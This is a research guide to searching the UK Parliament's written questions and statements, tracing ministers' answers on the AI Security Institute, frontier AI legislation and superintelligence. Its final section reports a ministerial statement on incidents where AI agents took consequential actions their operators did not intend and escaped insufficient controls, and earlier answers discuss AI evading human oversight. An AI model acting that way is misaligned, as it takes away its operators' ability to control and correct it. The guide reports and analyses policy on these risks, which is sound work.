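# Using the UK Parliament's written questions and statements database to follow AI safety policy

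## How written questions work and how to search for those on AI safety

MPs and members of the House of Lords can submit written questions, usually to government departments, and ministers answer them in writing on the public record. The UK Parliament publishes the questions and answers on a single website, along with daily reports and the written statements that ministers make without being asked. For oral statements, and for any written material from before 2014, UK Parliament's *Written questions, answers and statements* refers readers to Hansard, the official report of what members say in the two Houses. Oral questions are also in Hansard, so a search of written questions will not find, for example, a Lords exchange about the labour market risks of superintelligent AI that Westminster Brief has republished.

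The AI safety entries worth finding concern the AI Security Institute (AISI), frontier AI and superintelligence. AISI is the government body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and whether and how to legislate on them remains an open question. Superintelligence is AI that would surpass human abilities in all areas. Ministers also call it "artificial superintelligence" or "ASI".

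### From draft to published answer

Farrah Bhatti, who runs the Commons Table Office, described the process in the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). An MP, or a member of the MP's staff with delegated access, submits ("tables") the question through an online system called MemberHub. Clerks in the Table Office then check it against the rules in *Erskine May*, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. The question has to seek information or press for action, and the MP is responsible for the accuracy of any facts in it. A newspaper report is not normally a good enough basis. An MP also may not repeat a question that a minister has already answered, unless circumstances have changed.

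A clerk who doubts a question "cards" it, or asks the MP to discuss it. Clerks used to card about a quarter of questions. They carded 15% in the 2024–26 session and only 6% early in the session that began in May 2026, under the same rules. A session is a parliamentary working period, often about a year long, that opens with a King's Speech. But clerks have become better at catching duplicates. According to the answer to Commons question 21252, tabled on 28 August 2026, an internal AI tool now lists earlier questions that are at least 80% similar to a new one.

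Two of these practices affect what a researcher can infer from an absence of questions. If nobody has asked about AISI's budget for six months, the last answer may still stand, in which case the clerks would reject a repeat. The subject may also be blocked. When a department declines to answer on a subject, most often on grounds of national security, the Table Office stops accepting questions to that department about it. Blocks lapse at the end of the session, and other departments can still be asked. A block is possible for AISI because its work is closely tied to national security.

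The clerks have no control over answers. Policy officials in the department draft most of them, and the Civil Service blog's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021) advises officials to keep "some pre-prepared lines to hand". This largely explains why ministers' answers on AI repeat each other, sometimes word for word. A department can also transfer a question to another, so the minister who replies may not be the one the MP asked.

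When an answer is due depends on the type of question. For a named day question, which exists only in the Commons, the MP sets the date. UK Parliament's standing orders require at least two days' notice, not counting the weekend. All other Commons written questions are ordinary. The site gives each of these a date for answer, the second sitting day after tabling, but this is only the first day on which a minister could reply. By the convention Bhatti described, an answer within five working days of that date is on time and one that takes more than ten is late. So if the clerks publish a question on a Monday, its date for answer is Wednesday, and an answer on Tuesday of the following week is still on time.

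Other descriptions of the convention differ slightly. The Procedure Committee's *Written Parliamentary Questions* inquiry page counts five working days from tabling and gives departments a target of answering 85% on time. *Question Checker*, a tool for Commons librarians, allows seven calendar days, or ten working days for questions in the Lords. Anyone who calls an answer on AI late should state which rule they are using.

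Sometimes the first reply is a holding answer, a short note promising the full answer later. *Parliamentary Written Questions and Answers*, a guide to the answering system, marks holding answers as "House of Commons only". Ministers can correct an answer after publication. The database has separate fields for the original text and the date of the correction, and quotations should come from the corrected version.

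An MP who finds an answer unsatisfactory will often table a follow-up that begins "Pursuant to the Answer of", then gives the date and number of the earlier question. The Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026) puts such follow-ups at between 5% and 8% of Commons questions in the 2024–26 session, depending on the half-year. They are more useful than their share suggests, because each one leads the reader to an earlier question. For example, Question 21252 cites Question 2113, answered on 29 May 2026, about the same AI tool.

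At the end of a session, some questions get answers that contain no information. On 13 April 2026 an MP asked whether the Cabinet Office had used AI to help draft legislation and policy. Parallel Parliament, an independent site, has a copy of the entry in *Cabinet Office* (2026). The minister's answer, dated 29 April, said only that it had "not proved possible to respond" before prorogation, the formal close of the session. An almost identical question was submitted on 13 May, and Parallel Parliament has the minister's substantive answer, dated 19 May. A search limited to answered questions can return both. If an answer from the last days of a session is empty, it is worth looking for the same question at the start of the next.

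### Limits on questions, and on the cost of answers

An MP may submit up to 20 written questions electronically per sitting day, and any number of ordinary questions on paper. No more than five questions per sitting day may be named day questions, whether the MP submits them electronically or on paper. Peers may submit six written questions a day and twelve a sitting week. The Senior Deputy Speaker explained on 17 March 2026 that the daily limit is an old convention and that the House agreed the weekly limit in 2012 (Parallel Parliament, *House of Lords*, 2026).

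Recesses can make the dates of questions misleading. During a recess of a week or more, MPs can submit as many questions as they like, but the clerks publish them and send them to departments only on a "printing day" shortly before the House returns. A question about an AI incident, submitted in early August, may therefore not reach the department until September. In a recess of less than a week, questions count towards the limit for the next sitting day. In Commons question 47101, of 26 November 2026, an MP asked why questions from that month's short recess counted as tabled on 10 November.

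The rule for long recesses may change. The Procedure Committee proposed a limit of 20 questions for a recess of up to a week and ten more for each further week. The government backed the plan in November 2026 (Self, 2026, *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions*), but the Commons still had to approve it.

Ministers may decline to answer a question if finding the information would cost more than £850. The government sets this threshold by taking 140% of the £600 limit under the Freedom of Information Act and rounding to the nearest £50. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the Lords, explained this in an answer of 24 February 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) reproduces. In September, the Procedure Committee (2026) put the average cost of an answer at £219. A question about the government's view of superintelligence is unlikely to come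 near the threshold, but one that asks for every contract or meeting on AI across a department might.

### Searching the site and the API

The search form in UK Parliament's *Find written questions and answers* accepts keywords or a UIN, the number that identifies a question or statement. Users can also filter by date ranges for tabling and answering, House, member, whether a minister has answered, and answering body (the department or office to which the question is addressed). Written statements have a separate search page.

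For anything that needs repeating or counting, the API is better. This is an interface through which a program, or simply a browser, can request the database's records directly. Parliament's developer page for the *Written Questions Service API* links to the technical specification, and MetaCPAN's *WebService::UK::Parliament::WrittenQuestions* sets out the same specification in readable form. A complete query for "superintelligence" in both Houses, which works as a line in a browser's address bar, is:

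```
questions-statements-api.parliament.uk/api/writtenquestions/questions?searchTerm=superintelligence&tabledWhenFrom=2014-01-01&house=Bicameral&expandMember=true&skip=0&take=20
```

Everything after the question mark in the URL is a parameter. `searchTerm` searches the content of each item. `tabledWhenFrom` and `tabledWhenTo` set a range of tabling dates, written year first, and `answeredWhenFrom` and `answeredWhenTo` do the same for answers. `house` can be Commons, Lords or Bicameral. `take` sets how many records are returned, 20 by default, and `skip` sets how many to pass over, so the second page needs `skip=20` and the third `skip=40`. `expandMember=true` returns members' details along with their ID numbers. `answeringBodies` limits a search to particular departments by ID number, and `members` does the same for MPs and peers.

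This query covers only questions. For written statements, the path changes to `/api/writtenstatements/statements`, and `madeWhenFrom` replaces `tabledWhenFrom`. Running both queries every time is worthwhile because some of the government's fullest accounts of its AI policy are in statements.

API record 1908614, a typical result, holds Commons question 3880, tabled on 21 May 2026, about security testing when public bodies buy AI systems. These are its most useful fields. Their definitions mostly follow the field list in *Commons Written Questions*, a dataset from the British civic technology charity mySociety.

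| Field | Value in this record | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | 1908614 | Parliament's internal number, unique to the question |
| `uin` | 3880 | The public number, unique only together with the date |
| `askingMemberId` | 5203 | Alison Griffiths, Conservative MP for Bognor Regis and Littlehampton |
| `dateTabled` | 21 May 2026 | Date of tabling |
| `isNamedDay` | true | The MP set the date for the answer |
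| `dateForAnswer` | 8 June 2026 | The date she set |
| `dateAnswered` | 11 June 2026 | Three days after it |
| `answerIsHolding` | false | This is the full answer, not a holding one |
| `answerIsCorrection` | false | The minister has not corrected it |
| `answeringBodyId` | 216 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| `heading` | Artificial Intelligence: Public Sector | Title on the public page |

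The record also has fields for the full text of the question and answer, attachments, any interest the MP has declared, and other questions the minister answered together with this one.

Griffiths asked whether the department had assessed the use of independent security checks and red-team testing (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) as requirements when buying AI. The minister replied with a European security standard, security clauses in contracts and a programme of red teaming for critical government assets, but did not say whether the department had made the assessment. The database still classes the question as answered, so the text is worth reading closely.

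### Searches that lose results

The first difficulty in searching is that the institute has changed its name. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, as Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee by letter. A search for the present name alone misses most earlier records. For example, it misses API record 1753080, in which a minister wrote of putting the "AI Safety Institute on a permanent footing", the sort of commitment that a study of AI legislation needs. A fuller search uses both names and "AISI".

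Vocabulary causes more trouble than that, because members use different terms for the subject. In late 2025 an MP asked about "artificial superintelligence" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A week later Lord Robathan, a Conservative peer, asked about "superintelligent AI", and the minister's answer used the terms AGI (artificial general intelligence) and ASI (Parallel Parliament). In February 2026 an MP asked how the technology department defined "AI loss of control" (Parallel Parliament).

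A search for "superintelligence" would probably still find Lord Robathan's question, since the word appears in the answer. It could easily miss Lords question HL3440, of 11 September 2026, because the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park asked about international regulation of "superintelligent artificial intelligence", and the minister replied about "frontier AI". Griffiths's question on red teaming does not mention AISI, frontier AI or superintelligence.

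The remedy is to search separately for "superintelligence", "superintelligent", "ASI", "AGI", "frontier AI", "loss of control" and "red team", then merge the results and remove duplicates by `id`. Short abbreviations will return some irrelevant results. Another option is Parliamentary Search, a separate service that covers both Houses back to the early 1990s. Its staff index the material by subject, which UK Parliament's *Welcome to Parliamentary Search* calls "more powerful than a simple keyword search".

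Filtering by department used to be a sensible way to narrow the results. Until the summer of 2026, most questions on AI policy went to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, number 216 in the API. On 22 July the government announced that it was dividing the department's work among others. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, online safety to the culture department, and science and innovation to an enlarged business department. Anyone still filtering on 216 will find almost no AI safety questions from that summer onwards, and might wrongly conclude that MPs had lost interest.

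More than one department deals with AI safety. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), which the Cabinet Office issued on 7 September as written statement HCWS314, told the Commons about a series of incidents with AI agents. Kanishka Narayan is the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, and a letter to him in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) gives his post as belonging to both the Cabinet Office and the new business department. The Foreign Office answered Lord Goldsmith, and also Commons question 45125, of 19 November 2026, on what the UK would do about AI security during its G20 presidency. At least for anything after July 2026, it is therefore better to leave the answering body blank and sort the results by department afterwards.

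A question number needs a date to identify a question, because numbers start again with each session. Commons questions had reached 3880 on 21 May 2026 and 47101 by 26 November, and the next session will have its own 3880. An API request for a question by its UIN therefore has to include the date. A full citation gives the House, number and date of tabling, as in "Commons, 3880, 21 May 2026". Lords question numbers begin with HL, and statement numbers begin with HCWS or HLWS.

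The last trap is that the list shown before a search seems to cover only the current session. On 12 October 2026 it held 37,711 questions. That cannot be the whole archive, because departments answered 80,810 written questions in 2025 alone, by the Procedure Committee's count. It is about what one would expect from the current session, in which the Commons had passed question number 30,000 and the Lords number 3,600 by mid-September. It is safer to enter a starting date and then check the oldest result to see what period the results cover. Explicit dates are also safer in the API, because *Question Checker* warns that the filter for the current session "isn't working as expected".

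### Copies and datasets

Several independent sites republish the questions, and some are easier to search than the original. Parallel Parliament accepts AND and OR between terms, so one search can cover half a dozen names for superintelligence, and it sends alerts to subscribers. Its labels need checking, though. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2025) lists a question to the Secretary of State for Culture, Media and Sport under the "Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport". Ian Murray, who replied, is listed there as a minister in the technology department. Citations should therefore come from Parliament's own page.

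Beyond the Vote arranges questions by MP and department, which helps when profiling one MP. Its *Written questions by Snowden* lists 2,133 questions from the Conservative MP Andrew Snowden. The count is labelled "this session" in one place and "this parliament" in another, which are different periods, so it is unclear which one it covers.

mySociety's dataset is the most convenient copy for counting questions. It is a ready-made table, and each row has the MP's name, the department, the full text and a link to the official page. But it begins in September 2023 and covers only the Commons, so it leaves out Lord Robathan's and Lord Goldsmith's questions. A count of parliamentary interest in superintelligence also needs the Lords records from the API.

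## Tracing the government's position on the AI Security Institute and frontier AI legislation

Since the start of 2025, ministers have answered written questions about whether the government will legislate on frontier AI and what legal status it wants for AISI. No single answer settles either issue. Ministers have changed their wording several times, and the changes are often more informative than any one answer.

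A reader can compare the answers by putting them in order of the date the minister replied, not the date of tabling. In each answer, the reader can mark what the minister commits to and which verb is used, since "will introduce" is a much stronger promise than "is considering", and then note which phrases from the previous answer have gone. The last step is to check the answer against the question, which often has several parts, and mark any the minister passed over.

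A missing phrase is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the government has reversed its position. The MP may have asked about something slightly different, or officials may have changed their standard wording for reasons unrelated to policy.

### The commitment of January 2025

The sequence begins with Commons question 22249, tabled on 7 January 2025. An MP asked whether the technology secretary would propose legislation to address safety concerns about AI and ensure its responsible development and deployment. The minister replied on 15 January that the government intended to keep a manifesto commitment to introduce "new, binding requirements on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The proposals would also put the AI Security Institute on a permanent footing.

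This is a firm commitment on substance, but the minister gave no timetable and named no bill. "Permanent footing" is also vague, since it could mean an Act of Parliament or just a secure budget. SCL's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, gives more detail. The government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on its proposals "shortly". It also said it would place the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers.

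So the government had promised to bind the companies and to write the institute into law, but not to let the institute give companies orders. Several later questions are about that power, and a minister could have answered "no" to them without breaking the January commitment.

The institute changed its name in February 2025, and Kyle (2025) explained why in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement of 24 February (HCWS462 in the Commons, HLWS454 in the Lords). Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected the work the team had always done on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added that freedom of speech and bias were matters for other parts of the department, and that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

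The change included a new team and a new instruction on testing, so it was more than the clarification Kyle presented it as. The statement says the institute's work "doesn't centre on" bias or free speech, while the letter that Kyle (2025) sent to the committee's chair on the same day says more bluntly that it "will not focus on" them. Neither document mentions binding requirements or a permanent footing, but both are about the institute's name, so readers can infer little from the omission.

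### Answers from July 2025 to April 2026

The first direct question about the institute's powers is Commons question 66798, tabled on 10 July 2025, in which an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers. None of the four sentences in the reply, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), mentions the institute. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the technology department, wrote that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use". Under this approach, each sector's existing regulator deals with AI in that sector, so the medicines regulator, for example, would handle AI in a medical device.

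Clark's answer does not mention the binding requirements, the handful of companies or the permanent footing, although she had a natural opening to repeat the January commitment. She neither confirmed nor ruled out statutory powers. Her rule was for "most" AI systems and the January commitment was for a few companies, so the government could have held both positions. The answer therefore does not show that the government had abandoned its plan.

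Commons question 70176, tabled on 22 July, asked what assessment the department had made of the merits of an independent AI regulator. The minister answered on 1 September, after the summer recess, but did not say whether any assessment existed. The answer repeats Clark's July text with one word removed, so "working proactively with regulators" became "working with regulators". That change is too small to support conclusions about policy. Because the department gave the same reply to two different questions, the two answers count as one piece of evidence.

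The same minister gave the January and September answers, since the `answeringMemberId` field in the API record is 4822 for both. A new minister's views therefore cannot explain the change.

In the Lords, a peer asked in question HL10993 of 14 October 2025 whether the government would expand AISI's advisory role "to include binding regulatory functions". Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that the institute's job is scientific research into the most serious emerging risks, including those from autonomous systems (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). She came close to saying "no" but did not say it. She also wrote that the most advanced systems pose "distinct opportunities and risks", but she gave only the usual rule for "most AI systems" and left open what rule would apply to the most advanced ones, which AISI tests.

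In a Commons debate on 10 December, which Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) reproduces, an MP called it "profoundly disappointing" that the government would not introduce an AI bill that session. The MP also wanted a stronger statutory remit for AISI.

In Commons question 104876, of 12 January 2026, an MP asked what progress the department had made on an AI bill, what the timetable was, and what interim steps it was taking on AI risks. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, replied to the first two parts with one sentence: "The government does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions." This is a standard reply, and readers can infer little from it alone. But a year earlier a minister had stated an intention to legislate without giving a date, so Narayan could have said whether the government intended to legislate without discussing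 the timetable.

Narayan answered the third part at length, listing steps that included new offences covering intimate images and "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude pictures of real people, and work on how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. None of these steps requires companies to make frontier models safe. On frontier AI, Narayan pointed to AISI's research and promised that the government would "not hesitate to act where evidence suggests that further action is necessary", but did not say what evidence would be enough.

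The last answer in the series came on 28 April 2026. In Commons question 128813, an MP asked about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that AISI had tested over 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that its findings had led to changes "before deployment". Narayan was describing a collaboration rather than the requirement the MP had asked about. Deployment is also a later stage than development, and a developer can build a dangerous system and use it internally long before deploying it to the public.

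In these answers, from July 2025 to April 2026, ministers neither repeated nor withdrew the January commitment. On 4 June 2026, a peer said that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but "have hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer attributed this to a fear of impeding growth.

### The statement of 12 October 2026

The fullest account of the government's policy on AI security is a written statement, HCWS357, which Baroness Twycross repeated in the Lords as HLWS365. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) covers half a dozen subjects in the same confident tone, so it helps to separate what the government was doing from what it was only considering.

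| Subject | What Narayan told the Commons | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models before release | AISI is evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Under way |
| Government cyber defences | An "urgent extension" of a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Announced |
| Incidents caused by AI agents | "We are developing our plans" for the government's response | In preparation |
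| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | "We are considering how the regime can be strengthened" | Under consideration |
| Checking developers' claims | The government "will explore" how British hardware expertise could help | Under consideration |
| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Lord Vallance chairs it, and it reports directly to the Prime Minister | In existence |

The cyber defence programme is the most concrete item. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. The plan for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) is much less advanced. Narayan promised in the opening paragraphs to "establish a specialist capability" for major incidents, but further down described this as "the first steps" towards a plan. A researcher who quotes only the opening would overstate what the government had done.

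The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan suggested that it might also cover near-miss reporting and lessons from AI incidents, and spoke of consulting "the operators who would need to deliver" any changes. Those operators are bodies like hospitals and water companies, whereas the January 2025 commitment was about the companies that build the models. Narayan did not mention that commitment.

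The phrase "point of use" is also missing from the statement. Narayan was writing about security, so its absence does not mean that the government had given up on sector regulators.

Narayan wrote that ministers had worked with the labs and the US government to "retain" AISI's access to models before release, but did not explain why that access had been in doubt. Readers need a source outside the database to understand why. The Telegraph had reported the day before that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, and had since reversed that request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the report.

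### Checking the result outside the database

Ministers also state policy in letters, speeches, interviews and amendments to bills. The first thing to check there is what became of the items under consideration. In one case the government acted almost at once. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported on 24 October that it had tabled a new clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill the week before. The clause would reportedly give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith's article is a critical comment piece, so it is worth checking against the clause itself, which is among the bill's papers. If Smith's description is right, the clause goes well beyond the near-miss reporting that Narayan had mentioned.

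In September, the government had still neither committed to a dedicated AI law nor ruled one out. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had written to ask about its approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This goes further than the January refusal to speculate, but it does not commit the government to any intervention.

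Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Its members, who come from three parties, pointed out that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They listed ten gaps, including no statutory power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt deployment. They recommended targeted legislation and regulation, together with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

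The report is also a useful check on the April answer, in which Narayan cited AISI's testing record in reply to a question about compulsory assessments. The committee praised the same work but stressed that AISI "is not a regulator". It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if AISI and the company disagree about whether the model is safe.

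The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out his position on 30 November before the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for international agreement on four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The announcement contains no frontier AI bill. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British law.

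Byrne told Burnham that the guardrails echoed many of the committee's own principles. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham also suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI labs. The two positions do overlap, but the committee wants Parliament to impose such safeguards by law, while Burnham was describing a basis for talks with other governments.

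The clearest statement came a week later, outside Parliament, when Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reported that he rejected calls for a new law to regulate frontier AI. In April, an MP had asked about the merits of compulsory independent assessments and received a description of AISI in reply.

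Together, these sources justify the conclusion that by early December 2026 the government had no plan to introduce the kind of frontier AI law that ministers had promised in January 2025, when Keir Starmer was Prime Minister. The dropped phrases alone could not support that conclusion. The government was instead seeking some powers through a cybersecurity bill and pursuing an international agreement. Burnham left room for a British law later, but Reynolds's objection would apply for as long as Britain was legislating alone.

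### The arguments over a frontier AI law

The government's main argument is that legislation could reduce Britain's access to the most capable models. The companies that build them are mostly American or Chinese, and AISI can test their models before release only because the companies agree to it. Reynolds fears that a British law would lead them to withhold their models from the country. He added that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. Constantin also cites a report in The Guardian that officials worry a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American systems. Britain would then have stricter rules but know less about the risks.

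Ministers also argue that AI has too many uses for one regulator to oversee, and that the present arrangement already produces safer models. The Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services.

Critics reply that cooperation lasts only as long as the companies want it to. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne says that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". He has also argued, in a direct reply to Reynolds, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain,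 as Woollacott reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026).

Delaying legislation also has drawbacks. In the December 2025 debate, the MP who regretted the lack of a bill gave the example of deepfake pornography, which Parliament left out of the Online Safety Act 2023 and was only then addressing in another bill. The MP described regulation that arrives years after a technology has spread as "damage control".

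This dispute depends largely on whether companies would withhold their models. The best evidence available is the American request of 2026. It supports Reynolds, because it shows that early access is fragile and that a foreign government can interrupt it. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so avoiding legislation did not protect the access either. Neither side can point to a developer that left Britain because of a safety law. Reynolds's argument is much stronger against a regulator with the power to block a release than against a duty to report serious incidents, which would give a company less reason to leave.

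The government normally replies to a select committee report within two months, so its response to *Guardrails for growth* is due around 18 January 2027. The response will be on the committee's own pages and not among the written answers. For answers given since the October statement, this query searches both Houses:

```
questions-statements-api.parliament.uk/api/writtenquestions/questions?searchTerm=AI%20Security%20Institute&answeredWhenFrom=2026-10-13&house=Bicameral&expandMember=true
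```

The `%20` stands for a space. It is worth repeating the search with "frontier AI" and "Cyber Security and Resilience Bill".

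## Tracing the government's position on superintelligence and loss of control

Readers can compare ministers' answers on frontier AI legislation with the January 2025 commitment, but they have no similar baseline for answers on superintelligence. Officials reused one standard text for months with small changes, so the useful part of an answer is usually what the minister added. Answers on loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system, follow much the same pattern.

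### The standard answer

Between November 2025 and January 2026, ministers answered five questions on superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI) in nearly the same words. In all five answers, they acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" but said the possibility of such AI "must be taken seriously". In four, they added that AI's growing capabilities may worsen existing risks and create new ones, and that AISI's role is to build an evidence base on these risks, which include loss of control and help with chemical and biological weapons.

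| Question and date of tabling | What the member asked | What the minister added | Did the minister answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords, HL11310, 24 October 2025 | Has the government assessed the risk of superintelligent AI to national security? | Fraud as a further risk; AISI works with experts and companies | No |
| Lords, HL11455, 29 October 2025 | Which legal powers is it considering for superintelligent AI that threatens national security? | Existing rules, such as data protection, already cover AI; "further steps where required" | No, the minister named no power |
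| Commons, 94824, 26 November 2025 | How is the department monitoring superintelligence and ensuring appropriate regulation? | "Further steps, where required" | On monitoring, in part; on regulation, no |
| Lords, HL12651, 3 December 2025 | What assessment has it made of the risks of superintelligent AI? | Nothing | In part, with risks that apply to any advanced AI |
| Commons, 105063, 12 January 2026 | What is the department doing to develop AGI safety mechanisms? | Preparing for "very rapid AI progress" | No, the minister named no mechanism |

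HL11310 is the clearest case, because a yes or no would have been enough and Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave neither. She may have had security reasons, but ministers normally say so, which at least tells the reader that they have refused to answer. For example, when an MP asked what the department knew about AISI's assessment of Grok, the chatbot from the American company xAI, Kanishka Narayan declined to comment "due to commercial and security sensitivities".

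On 7 November Baroness Lloyd wrote that "the UK needs to be prepared". The next three answers to use that sentence, from two ministers in two Houses, all contain a grammatical slip, "the UK need to be prepared", so officials were evidently copying from one document. Slips like this make good search terms because unrelated answers are unlikely to share them.

The five answers therefore amount to one statement of policy. The government considers superintelligence possible, but it gave no date or probability and did not say whether companies should try to build it.

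The January answer differs from December's in three ways. It no longer mentions ASI, probably only because the MP had asked about AGI. But it also says AISI's evidence is meant to help the government "prepare for" the risks, rather than "understand" them, and it adds a sentence about very rapid progress. One answer would be weak evidence of a shift, but ministers used the phrase about rapid progress again in March.

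### What narrower questions obtained

The government has a separate standard answer on loss of control. An early version appears in the reply to Commons question 98531, tabled on 9 December 2025, in which an MP asked about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The phrase comes from a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing for a Lords debate. Narayan replied that many experts take the possibility seriously and that it "warrants close attention". He also mentioned the Alignment Project, a fund distributing up to £15 million for research into keeping AI systems in line with human values.

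On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, put 14 questions on AI to the technology department, most of them quite specific. Parallel Parliament's page *Iqbal Mohamed* lists them all with Narayan's answers, twelve of which used one of two standard texts.

The government answered five questions on loss of control with the first text. In Commons question 114725, the MP asked how the department defines the term and whether other departments share the definition. Narayan referred to models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways" and to AI's ability to evade human control, but did not define the term or say whether departments share a definition. The MP got the same reply when asking whether the department had run scenario planning exercises, how departments coordinate their preparations, and whether ministers would assess the merits of a power to direct developers during an incident.

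The text no longer included the phrase "warrants close attention", which had appeared in December. The research fund had grown to £27 million, and a new closing sentence promised legislation on the basis of evidence "where any serious gaps exist". The larger fund is a concrete change. The new promise is weaker than the commitment of January 2025 because it makes legislation depend on evidence that the government itself would judge.

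The second text was the reply to seven questions. In Commons question 114731, the MP asked whether the government would publish an AI security strategy. Narayan wrote about preparing for "very rapid progress with transformative impacts" and pointed to the existing National Security Strategy, but did not say whether there would be a separate one for AI. The reply to 114726, on the risks of advanced AI across government, is the same word for word. In two of the seven, the MP asked the same question, once about the "AI Safety Institute" and once using its new name.

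Commons question 114727, on the adequacy of risk modelling for frontier AI, received an individually worded answer, but the answer did not assess whether the modelling was adequate. Narayan wrote that part of AISI's role is to make the evaluation of AI risk "more scientifically rigorous and reliable". This suggests that there is room for improvement but does not indicate how much.

The most informative reply to a question tabled that day came from another department, the Cabinet Office. In Commons question 114724, an MP asked it whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats, would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, then a minister there, did not say, but he disclosed that the technology department kept its own AI risk register, which already included such scenarios. Narayan, a minister in the technology department, did not mention that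 register when answering the question about definitions eight days later. Narayan's reply therefore does not show that the department had never worked out what loss of control might involve.

Even a narrow question may not get a useful answer, so it helps to ask more than one department, and to ask who is responsible for something. In January, the same independent MP had asked whether the government had set thresholds for dangerous weapons-related capabilities in frontier models. Narayan replied that the technology department does not set them in other departments' areas, and named four departments that manage those risks, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. In Lords question HL14455, tabled on 9 February, a peer asked how the government would keep AI safety frameworks effective as systems become more autonomous. Baroness Lloyd replied that these frameworks are "developers'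 own risk management policies" and that developers would have to adapt them. Neither answer offers much reassurance, but both show who ministers think is responsible.

An MP tried another approach in Commons question 121999, tabled on 18 March. The MP repeated a phrase from the standard text about AISI's research into AI that could evade human control, and asked how AISI systematically receives information about incidents in critical national infrastructure, which would be essential to such research. Narayan replied on 27 March that "close collaboration with industry" makes information-sharing possible, but did not name any reporting system. One would expect this answer if AISI depended on companies to volunteer information, though it does not rule out a confidential arrangement.

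### The statement and the answer of September 2026

Until the summer of 2026, ministers wrote about loss of control as a possibility. In written statement HCWS314, of 7 September, Narayan described actual incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators had not intended.

Narayan conceded more than ministers had in any of the earlier written answers. Narayan wrote that the incidents happened because highly capable models were running "without sufficiently robust controls to contain them", and that capabilities could pose a "significant risk to public safety and national security" if they advance faster than the techniques for controlling them. AISI had stopped all relevant activity after its own incident and was tightening the security of its tests.

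The statement also includes details that make the incidents seem less serious. All of them arose in testing or development environments, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced, and Narayan wrote that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. But Narayan also wrote that the affected organisations had met their countries' cyber security standards. Both claims can be true if those running the agents failed to take the necessary precautions. In that case, an organisation can follow the rules and still be harmed by someone else's poorly contained AI. Quoting only the claim about prevention would make the problem look closer to solved than it does in Narayan's full account.

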